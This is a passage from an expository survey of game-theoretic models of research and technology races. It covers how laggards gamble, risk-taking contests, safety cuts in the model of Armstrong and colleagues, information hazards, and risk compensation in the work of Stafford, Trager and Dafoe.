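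The laggard's strategy has the same form in all three cases, although k* varies. It gambles for as long as it stays in the race, however poor the gamble is. If it did safe research instead, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The leader would then be certain to win, and the laggard's spending would be wasted. In this model, a laggard that isn't willing to gamble should therefore leave at once.

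Liu shows that each case has only one equilibrium that satisfies the standard equations for optimal play, but leaves open whether other equilibria exist.

### How far behind a laggard keeps trying

The exit gap k* has a simple formula when the risky line is exactly as fast as the safe one on average, so that π = 0. Let x be an actor's lead, which is negative when it is behind, and let V(x) be its expected profit from that position. The laggard gambles and the leader does not, so the lead moves at random with no trend. Expected profit then satisfies

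(r + λ)V = −c + ½σ²V″ when the actor is behind

(r + λ)V = λP − c + ½σ²V″ when it is ahead.

The left-hand side accounts for discounting and the chance that the race ends. The right-hand side contains the running cost, the leader's chance of collecting the prize, and the value of spread. The value of spread depends on V″, the curvature of V, which is positive where V is convex.

The laggard quits at x = −k*. Its expected profit there is zero, and so is the slope of V, since otherwise it would do better to quit slightly earlier or later. Writing ξ for √(2(r+λ))/σ, the only solution that meets both conditions is

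V(x) = c/(r+λ) · [cosh(ξ(x + k*)) − 1]

where cosh z is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). At x = k*, the rival quits instead, which leaves the actor with the profit from racing alone, (λP − c)/(r+λ). The solution for the leader is therefore

V(x) = (λP − c)/(r+λ) − D · sinh(ξ(k* − x))

where sinh z is half the difference between exp(z) and exp(−z), and D is a constant. The two solutions have to join smoothly at x = 0. Matching their slopes gives D = c/(r+λ) · sinh(ξk*)/cosh(ξk*), and matching their values then gives

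cosh(2ξk*) = φ cosh(ξk*).

The general condition in Liu's appendix reduces to the same equation when π = 0 and both actors have the same exit gap. Since cosh(2z) = 2cosh²(z) − 1, this is a quadratic equation in cosh(ξk*), and its positive solution gives

k* = σ/√(2(r+λ)) · arccosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8))/4]

where arccosh is the inverse of cosh.

Suppose, for example, that the leader makes the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year, σ is 1, and the actors do not discount the future. The factor in front of arccosh is then 1, and the gap is measured in years of safe work.

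| Prize, in years of running costs | φ | Gap at which the laggard quits | Chance of winning from one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 years | None (it quits) |
| 20 | 10 | 2.31 years | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 3.91 years | 18% |

A prize 25 times as large makes the exit gap less than five times as wide. Once the prize is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 years to the gap. Similarly, doubling the prize in the staged race made up for about one extra discovery. Here, as in the staged race, the laggard's chances shrink exponentially with the gap. If it never quit, it would have a 37 percent chance of drawing level before the leader finished from one year behind, 14 percent from two years and 5 percent from three.

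A riskier gamble does much more than a larger prize to keep the laggard in the race. The exit gap is proportional to the spread, σ, so doubling σ doubles the gap from 2.31 to 4.62 years when the prize is worth 20 years of running costs. Multiplying the prize by five increases the gap by less. As σ approaches zero, so does the exit gap, and the model reproduces the result of Fudenberg and colleagues that a tiny lead ends the race.

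Even a very poor gamble can be worth taking. With the same prize, worth 20 years of running costs, Liu's general condition gives an exit gap of 1.79 years if the risky line is half as fast as safe research on average. The laggard still pursues a risky line that makes no progress on average until it is 1.45 years behind.

A faster rate of discovery makes the race more profitable, which encourages the laggard to stay, but it also leaves less time to catch up. For the same prize, the laggard quits at a gap of about 1.9 years if the leader needs ten years on average, 2.3 years if it needs three, and 1.8 years if it needs six months. A laggard therefore persists longest when the discovery is neither very near nor very distant.

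### Why a leader sometimes gambles

A leader normally avoids spread in outcomes because it would lose more from a setback than it would gain from an equal advance. But when the laggard is about to quit, one more step forward would end the rivalry, while one step back would still leave the leader well ahead. At the laggard's exit point, the curvature of the leader's expected profit falls to zero. Spread then no longer lowers that profit, so the leader will gamble if the riskier option is even slightly faster on average. Liu calls this the preemptive motive.

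The motive applies only if the risky line is faster on average. In the example with a prize of 20 years of running costs, if the risky line is 10 percent faster, the leader gambles when the laggard is within about 0.4 years of its exit point. If the risky line is at least 35 percent faster, the leader gambles whatever the size of its lead. Both actors' progress then varies at random, which widens the exit gap by a factor of √2, from 2.31 years to 3.27.

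These results assume that the laggard has no chance of making the discovery until it takes the lead. Liu also extends the model to give the laggard a chance, though a smaller one than the leader's. The pattern stays the same unless the laggard's own chance of winning is high enough to cover its running cost, in which case it never quits.

The extended model also shows how an organiser who wants the discovery quickly should divide the prize money. Suppose the leader makes discoveries at a rate of 0.5 a year and the laggard at 0.1. If the prize money equals three years of one actor's running costs, the organiser should offer all of it to the winner. If it equals four years of those costs, the organiser should split it almost evenly, because the loser's share is then large enough to keep both actors in the race until the end. This advice assumes that an actor either pays the full running cost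 or leaves. If actors could stay in while doing very little, an almost even split would give them little reason to work.

### Gambling in secret

When actors cannot see each other's progress, they must decide how much to gamble without knowing how much they need. Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, start from casino tournaments, where players pay to enter, receive chips, and gamble with them, and the player with the most chips at the end wins the prize. In the model, each player starts with the same stake, which moves up and down at random, usually with a downward trend. Players can stop whenever they like but must stop if they go bankrupt. They never see each other's stakes or know when the others have stopped.

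If the gamble loses money on average, the players as a group would lose nothing by stopping at once. But stopping at once cannot be an equilibrium, as Feng and Hobson (2016) explain in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law*. If both players have 100 chips and one stops immediately, the other can gamble until it has 101 chips or none. In a fair game it reaches 101 with probability 100/101, so it wins about 99 percent of the time. A rival can exploit any other predictable stopping point in the same way.

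Players therefore have to be unpredictable. With two players and a fair gamble, each one's final stake is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice its starting stake. If both start with 100 chips, a player who ends with 50 wins a quarter of the time, one who ends with 100 wins half the time, and one who ends with 150 wins three quarters of the time. The chance of winning is proportional to the player's stake over this range, so a fair gamble within the range does not change it, and no player gains by changing its plan.

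More rivals lead to more extreme gambles. For n players who each start with x₀ in a fair game, Feng and Hobson (2018), in *Gambling in Contests with Regret*, give the probability that a player finishes with x or less as

F(x) = (x/(n·x₀))^(1/(n−1))

for any x up to n times the starting stake. With ten players who start with 100 chips, the final stakes range up to 1,000, but half the players finish with 2 chips or fewer. Feng and Hobson also found that punishing a loser who could have won by playing on has exactly the same effect as adding rivals.

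A player who starts behind takes more risk here too. Seel and Strack show that it should gamble until it either goes bankrupt or reaches the other player's starting stake, in which case it continues as an equal. If it starts with 50 chips against 100 and the gamble is fair, it goes bankrupt in this first phase half the time. Otherwise it has an even chance of winning, so it wins a quarter of the time overall. It never chooses to give up, because gambling has no running cost in this model.

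Surprisingly, players lose most when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable. Take two players who start with 100 chips each and a gamble with a standard deviation of 1 chip per unit of time. If the gamble loses 0.1 chips per unit of time on average, Seel and Strack's formula gives an average loss of 1.5 percent of the starting chips. If it loses only 0.01, the average loss is 8.6 percent, because players continue for about 860 units of time instead of 15, which more than cancels out the better odds. For a company that runs a contest between its managers, investments that lose a little on average can therefore do more damage than obviously bad ones.

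However, *Gambling in Contests* (Ryvkin and colleagues, 2022) shows that permitting gambles can raise both effort and earnings among equal competitors. When effort alone decides the winner, these competitors need to be unpredictable, so they vary their effort at random. This raises their average cost if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. For example, if the cost is the square of effort, a competitor that alternates at random between 0 and 2 has an average cost of 2, while one that works steadily at 1 has a cost of only 1. A competitor that can gamble with its results can work steadily and still be unpredictable.

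### How the division of rewards affects gambling

Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, extend Seel and Strack's contest by adding prizes for lower ranks. They call one division of the money more unequal than another if the top rank's share is at least as large, as are the combined shares of the top two ranks, the top three, and so on. More unequal rewards make players gamble for longer on average. Play lasts longest when the winner takes everything and ends soonest when every rank except the last gets the same amount. The result holds whether or not the gamble is favourable, because players care only about their rank.

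Whether longer gambling is desirable depends on whether the average player's result or the best player's matters more. More unequal rewards always raise the best player's average final stake, but they lower the average player's if the gamble loses money on average. With three players, a fair gamble and starting stakes of 100, Nutz and Zhang's formulas give an average winning stake of 180 when the winner takes everything and 135 when the top two share the prize equally. The average player finishes with 100 in both cases.

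Research races often resemble the contest in which only the best result matters, since one good design is enough and society can ignore the failed attempts. A winner-take-all prize then has the advantage of encouraging gambling. This argument holds only if failures harm nobody except the actors that gambled. None of the models of high-variance research described here includes a disaster, so in them a gamble can at worst leave an actor further behind or bankrupt.

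## The view that close races are the most dangerous

When haste can cause a disaster, the gap between the actors also affects the risk. A large lead gives the leader time to work carefully, but a leader with a rival close behind may have to cut safety to stay in front. On this view, the danger is greatest when the actors are level and know that they are level.

Armstrong and colleagues modeled the argument in 2013 and published the work in a journal in 2016. Their model has no running costs or random progress, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

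### A race decided by capability and safety

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As in the earlier worked example on cutting safety, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely (where e is enmity), and 0 if there is a disaster.

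The larger the upper limit μ, the more capability matters compared with haste. If μ is 0.1, a team that skips all precautions beats any fully safe rival, no matter how capable the rival is. If μ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes the result.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by Δ, and that it chooses safety s. To win, the laggard must push its own safety below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Undercutting pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

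s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is the highest level of safety that does not tempt the laggard to undercut it.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, so the disaster risk is 80 percent. The risk falls to 20 percent with a lead of 0.4 and to zero with a lead of 0.5 or more.

The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but it causes the danger. When the leader is ahead by 0.1, the laggard sets its own safety at 0.1, which makes their scores equal. The model gives ties to the leader, so the leader wins, but it would lose if it were any more careful. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If both had been completely safe, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5.

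To find the average risk, one has to weight each lead by how often it occurs. The gap between two random capabilities has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are the most common. For μ of at least e, the average risk is

∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

and the general formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same expression for two teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent.

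### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. A laboratory may, for example, know its budget and staff without knowing whether they suit the problem. All n teams then choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

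In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, the best safety level for a team of capability c is c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win and so rarely suffer the consequences.

The formulas give the following disaster risks for e = 0.5:

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
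|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When knowledge is public, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so extra teams make a close finish more likely. The exception is when knowledge is private and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

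Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, the finding that drew the most attention. They call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from spreading true information. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other cases in their model, but they acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low, as in the first two rows of the table.

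Public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge as μ rises, because one close rival is enough to make a leader reckless under public knowledge, whereas under private knowledge the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. For two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the formulas give a crossover at μ = [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e), which is 1.67 for e = 0.5.

### Reducing enmity by sharing the prize

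Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines another method, in which every firm promises to donate a share of the prize to good causes if it wins. Winning then matters less, since the donated share goes to the same causes whoever wins.

In the earlier example, enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1. Suppose both firms pledge to donate 90 percent of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar of its own profit. A safe victory is now worth 0.64 to the winner and 0.59 to the loser. That difference is too small to justify undercutting, so the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.64, and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.59. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize, because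 without the pledge it had an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, provided that they believe the winner will pay.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the other basic assumptions for two states but let luck affect the result. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance levels (capability minus safety), state 1 wins with probability

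exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is now the decisiveness of the race, not the speed multiplier of the earlier worked example. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance advantage of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 2, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the 2013 model returns.

Decisiveness should be low when researchers are searching a wide space of ideas and high when a new technology refines an old one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942, American officials could accurately forecast how much time remained. Over the same period, scientists stopped publishing their results on fission, and funding for the bomb rose sharply.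 The example fits the model only loosely, because open publication is not a safety measure and the United States had entered the war, which presumably also raised enmity.

Luck makes a close race safer because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. Suppose two level states both choose safety s. If one gives up a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. In the half of races that it would have won anyway, the cut costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance at

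s = min(1, 2/(me))

so a tie is completely safe if m is no higher than 2/e. In the 2013 model, a tie means certain disaster.

For unequal states, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the equilibrium numerically. At e = 1 the equations are simple enough to solve almost by hand, and they give these disaster risks:

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
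| None | 0% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 14% | 0% |

A tie is the most dangerous position in the three more decisive races, as the 2013 model predicts, but the safest at m = 2. There, neither of two level states gains by cutting safety, but a state that is behind does, because it will probably lose anyway. The view that close races are the most dangerous therefore holds only when decisiveness is high, even in the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues built to generalise it.

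When the gap is wide, the risk falls because the leader is more careful. At m = 6, the leader's safety rises from 0.33 in a tie to 0.95 when it is ahead by 1, while the laggard's falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The race is still safer overall because the leader wins 82 percent of the time. Only the leader competes less at this level of enmity, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe states that discover a wide gap as competing less. At lower enmity, a distant laggard has more reason to be careful, since it gains something if the leader wins safely.

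### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Public knowledge of capabilities can raise or lower safety. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but two states that know they are level both cut safety to win. If each state knows only its own capability, it has to choose one level of safety for all the rivals it might face, so it can't adjust to the actual gap.

Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a tie, the benefit of a small cut in safety is proportional to m, so halving m doubles the safety of tied states, up to the point of complete safety. With private knowledge, safety improves more slowly as m falls, because a weak state still expects to be behind and a strong one does not know how far ahead it is.

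Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. At these values of μ and e, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk in both cases, 49 percent, so the advantage of public knowledge in less decisive races is entirely due to luck.

States that know nothing about any capability, including their own, remain the safest. Their safety level is min(1, μ/(2eR)), where R = ln cosh(z)/z, z = mμ/2, and ln is the natural logarithm. R lies between 0 and 1 and rises with decisiveness. In the same example, these states take no risk until m reaches about 4.8, and even without luck their risk is only 20 percent.

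This revises the 2013 claim considerably. In their summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". They are comparing public with private knowledge, since learning one's own capability never makes the race safer in either model. This comparison matters more for policy, because laboratories and governments usually have some idea of their own capability and have to decide what to tell others.

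How decisive a race with m = 6 is depends on how one interprets the model. The formula for the probability of winning has the same form as a/(a+b) in the memoryless race, with exp(mk) as the arrival rate. If exp(mk) is taken literally as a rate, a state that gave up all safety at m = 6 would make the discovery about 400 times as fast as one that gave up none, which is hard to believe of any real project. At m = 0.7, skipping safety work only doubles the rate, and a tie is completely safe.

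But when progress accumulates, the faster state can be almost certain to win without such an extreme difference in speed. If both states have to complete thirty stages of random length, one that works twice as fast as the other wins more than 99 percent of the time, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many stages. At m = 6, a state needs a performance advantage of about 0.8 to win that often. Public knowledge is therefore most likely to be dangerous in a long project with many predictable steps, and least likely when success depends on one breakthrough.

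### When actors choose what to reveal

In both models, the amount of information is fixed from outside, but a real laboratory can often decide what its rivals learn, and it may have reasons to speak that have nothing to do with the race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders reduce the danger, but it also suggests that the laboratory is well advanced, because advanced projects find such evidence more often. A rival that thinks it is falling behind may then speed up.

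Suppose 70 percent of the laboratories that find such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it believes there is at least a 50 percent chance that it faces an advanced one. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. Giving a warning raises the laboratory's payoff by 1.1, but preparing it lowers the payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5.

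In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 40 percent of warnings. If it always sped up, only less advanced laboratories would publish, and it would have no reason to react. But it would not ignore every warning either, because then most of the laboratories that published would be advanced, and it would have a reason to speed up. Advanced laboratories publish 6 percent of their findings and the others 14 percent, so exactly half of the published warnings come from advanced laboratories.

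A subsidy that doubled the benefit of publishing to 2.2 would double the number of warnings, but the rival would now speed up after 80 percent of them. Half the warnings would still come from advanced laboratories, so an observer who saw only the warnings would miss the change in the rival's behaviour.

Voluntary warnings can still make everyone safer. If a laboratory's only benefit from publishing a warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, it publishes only when the defenders' response outweighs the added danger from its rival. Ding shows that in this case warnings always reduce the expected risk of an accident. A subsidy can remove this guarantee, because some laboratories then publish for the money.

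The rival speeds up in this model because it can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival instead. Secrecy has another drawback in races where firms could slow down together. Gan, describing the work of Fudenberg and Koh, points out that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

### Disasters caused by the loser

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. But real projects often test unfinished versions, and the eventual loser's tests can also go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ.

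Each state then takes more risk, because some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival. When states know no capabilities, their safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless their incentives would otherwise have been more than enough to make them completely safe. In the example with μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and no luck, giving both states equal weight lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the disaster risk from 20 to 56 percent. When states know their capabilities, the weaker one also tends to be less careful, so whether its mistakes can cause harm matters more.

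Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that minds disasters less takes more risks, which makes its rival less careful too. Drawing on research on military casualties, they suggest that democracies may be more averse to disaster than autocracies. If so, a democracy would cut more safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. However, the findings on casualties may not carry over to research accidents.

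### One choice, made once

The main weakness of these models is that all the actors choose their safety at the same moment and cannot change it afterwards. In the 2013 model, timing matters a great deal. If the leader can see the laggard's choice before responding, it can match any cut in safety and still win. As long as enmity is below 1, the laggard would rather lose to a safe leader than to a reckless one, so it chooses enough safety to let the leader be completely safe. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the disaster risk falls from 80 percent to zero. If the leader has to choose first, it does best to be completely safe and let the laggard win with a safety level just under 0.9, which makes the disaster risk about 10 percent. The leader's expected payoff is then about 0.45, compared with only 0.2 if it cut its own safety far enough to deter the laggard.

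Teams also cannot leave the race, and staying in it costs them nothing. When both teams in the same example choose at once, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.1. If it withdrew for good, the leader could be completely safe, and the laggard would get 0.5. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, so it could pay the laggard to leave and still gain. A running cost would give the laggard another reason to leave. The laggard's incentive to leave disappears at e = 1, where it gets nothing if the leader wins, and weakens when luck gives it a chance of winning.

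A laggard's promise to be careful would not have the same effect as its withdrawal. If the leader trusted the promise, it would take more care itself, and the laggard could then win by breaking the promise. Withdrawal makes the race safer only if the leader can see that its rival has stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the decision to enter, although most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme.

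Finally, actors in these models cannot wait and learn. Capabilities and decisiveness are fixed from the start, so a state cannot begin carefully, watch its rival's progress, and cut safety only if it has to. Other models allow this, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose their speed at every date and can pause. When a state can delay taking risks until it falls behind, an equal rival may be less dangerous than one that is behind but still close enough to catch up.

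## The view that a capable laggard is more dangerous than an equal rival

An actor level with its rival has an even chance of being first to master a technology safely, so it can reasonably wait. An actor that is behind will probably lose if it waits. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) therefore argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on races between states, that a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes their model as a race in which waiting permits further learning. In the one-shot model, by contrast, a tie is the worst position.

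The model concerns technologies that a state can use before it fully understands them, and with more or less caution. President Eisenhower, for example, gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it easier to stop an invasion quickly but also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

### Three levels of knowledge

Two states compete for a strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a chance α of moving up one level. The states see each other's levels and then simultaneously choose whether to wait or to deploy some version of the technology.

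A state can deploy any version up to the limit of its knowledge. At level 2 it can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. At level 1 it can only wait or deploy the weaker version, which is the strongest it can build.

Deploying at the limit causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying one level below the limit causes one with a lower probability, δ₁. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. An attempt with the weaker version ends the race, in victory or disaster, with probability p₁, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance". An attempt with the stronger version ends it with a higher probability, p₂. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. A coin toss decides the order if the versions are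 equally strong.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it to win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a shared disaster is worth −1, where e is again enmity.

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy and never randomise. When there are several, they study the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results describe the best case.

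### When one attempt is worth the risk

A simplified case, which is not the full model, shows why a laggard gambles. Suppose that it is certain to lose if it waits, and that it can make one attempt before that happens. The attempt ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability δ of disaster. Waiting gives the laggard −e. The attempt gives it −δ − (1 − p)e, which is better if

e · p > δ.

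With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the laggard gambles when enmity, e, is above 0.4. Gambling gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The higher the enmity, the less worse off a disaster leaves the laggard than losing the race would.

An actor that might win by waiting has less to gain from deploying a weaker version first. If it would lose with probability q by waiting, the condition becomes e · q · p > δ. For two tied states that both intend to wait, q is one half, so deploying the weaker version is worthwhile only if e · p₁ > 2δ₁.

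Tied states at level 2 can also gamble more safely. They can deploy the weaker version at risk δ₁, while a laggard at level 1 runs the higher risk δ₀ to achieve the same capability. Catching up therefore makes a laggard less desperate and its gambles less dangerous.

### No risk, a riskier tie or a riskier gap

The main result, Proposition 2, compares a tie at level 2 with a gap, in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. It holds if δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is in an intermediate range, and α is either low enough or high enough. There is then a threshold τ, somewhere between 2δ₁ and p₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, such that:

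- if e · p₁ is at most 2δ₁, neither position carries any risk;
- if e · p₁ is above 2δ₁ but no higher than τ, the tie is riskier;
- if e · p₁ is above τ, the gap is riskier.

Stafford and colleagues chart these regions for δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.25 and α = 0.01. Their chart shows which position is riskier but not by how much. Solving the model for the same values, with p₁ = 0.14, gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

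| Enmity | What the states do in a gap | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | Leader deploys the weaker version, laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Leader deploys the weaker version, laggard gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the states take no risks while one is ahead, but the laggard may catch up, and then both deploy the weaker version. At 0.5, the leader no longer waits, and a gap is almost as dangerous as a tie. In this example, the tie is never much worse than the gap, but at high enmity the gap is six times as dangerous.

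The jump comes at an enmity of about 0.79, which matches the simplified condition (0.11/0.14 ≈ 0.79). The simplified condition works well here because a leader that keeps deploying the weaker version will almost certainly win before the laggard learns anything new. At an enmity of 0.9, each of the laggard's attempts has only a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard tries anyway because it considers defeat nearly as bad as disaster.

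If the laggard were less capable, with p₁ at 0.115 instead of 0.14, an attempt would have only a 0.5 percent chance of winning, and the laggard would wait even at an enmity of 0.9. At high enmity, an improving laggard can therefore make the race more dangerous once its attempts become worth making. The race can then become safer when the laggard draws level and can use a less risky version.

Under the conditions of Proposition 2, the tie is safer when the laggard would deploy at the limit but tied states choose the weaker version. This requires an intermediate δ₀, because tied states would also deploy at the limit if doing so were much safer, and even a laggard would wait if it were much more dangerous. The tie can also be safer outside these conditions. If δ₁ is high enough, tied states take no risks at all. If δ₀ and δ₁ are both low, states may deploy at the limit in either position, but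 a laggard that catches up makes it more likely that somebody wins or masters the technology before a disaster occurs. In calculations over a wide range of other values, Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when enmity and low-tech performance were both high. However, the sixfold difference above depends on the assumption that one extra level of knowledge cuts the risk of the weaker version from 11 percent to 1 percent.

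### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. For example, a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes. In this model, making the strongest version of a technology safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen the weaker one.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3. The weaker version ends the race half the time and the stronger version 95 percent of the time. They set δ₁ to 5 percent and give each state a 25 percent chance of advancing each period. The race starts with a gap, and only δ₀, the risk of deploying at the limit, varies. The total risks below come from solving the model at these values.

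| Risk of one attempt at the limit | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Both always deploy at the limit | 18% |
| 17% to 20% | Leader deploys the weaker version and laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy at the limit | 9–10% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of an attempt at the limit from 22 to 16 percent. The total risk then rises from 4 to 17 percent, because both states now deploy at the limit. If they had not changed their behaviour, the improvement could have done no harm. Further improvements reduce the total, but it stays above 5 percent even if the strongest version becomes almost as safe as the weaker one.

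The laggard's decision also affects the leader's. When an attempt at the limit carries a 16 percent risk, the leader would choose the weaker version, with its 5 percent risk, if the laggard waited. Because the laggard gambles, the leader instead deploys its strongest version, which lets it go first and will probably end the race before the laggard gets a turn.

Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the states always deploy their strongest version when the risk of doing so is below about 31 percent. At that threshold, the total risk is 33 percent. Below it, the states have no further risks to take, so any safety improvement makes the race safer. Lower enmity never raises the disaster risk in this model.

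Proposition 1 establishes the effect for ties. If δ₁ is low enough and low-tech performance is in an intermediate range, total risk rises with δ₀ up to a threshold, then drops to a lower, constant level. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, the risk drops from 22 to 9 percent. The evidence for gaps comes from numerical calculations.

The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. States in the model have very few versions to choose from, so a tiny improvement can make them abandon all their caution at once. With a continuous range of versions, they might abandon it gradually. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, considers a complete reversal highly unlikely in practice. In that model, a reversal depends on restrictive assumptions about how safety improvements work and how performance determines the winner. However, the group expects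 risk compensation to cancel some or even all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough when companies have been holding back for safety reasons.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing small safety advances until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer so that states prefer it. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. In their example, major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear mistakes, and a partial advance in safety could end this restraint while substantial risks remain.

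### Changing the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues tested their results in three other versions of the model.

In one version of the model, a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as when the rapid replacement of biplanes by jets during the Second World War led to accidents that killed more than 15,000 people on American soil. States in this version have one less reason to rush, because a rival's accident would not harm them. Both propositions still hold, because a state that expects to lose still has a reason to take risks.

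Another version removes the perfectly safe level of knowledge, so that deploying at the limit is as dangerous at level 3 as at the lower levels, which weakens the reason to wait. Total risk still rises and then falls as deployment at the limit becomes more dangerous. A two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest position when either is low.

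With three racers, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie when both are high. At levels in between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

These versions of the model still assume that research advances at a fixed speed and costs nothing, so a laggard cannot work harder to catch up and, unlike in models where effort is expensive, saves nothing by quitting. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a large enough lead ended the race, states would cut the most corners near the gap at which the laggard gives up. If research were costly, a state might also deploy early to stop paying for it, although they think this would be rare.

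When a capable laggard is about to gamble, a third country could make the race safer by helping either side. It could help the laggard catch up, or help the leader move so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Either policy could backfire. For example, help that falls short of closing the gap may turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying, may work better than trying to change the gap between them.

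### Buying restraint with knowledge

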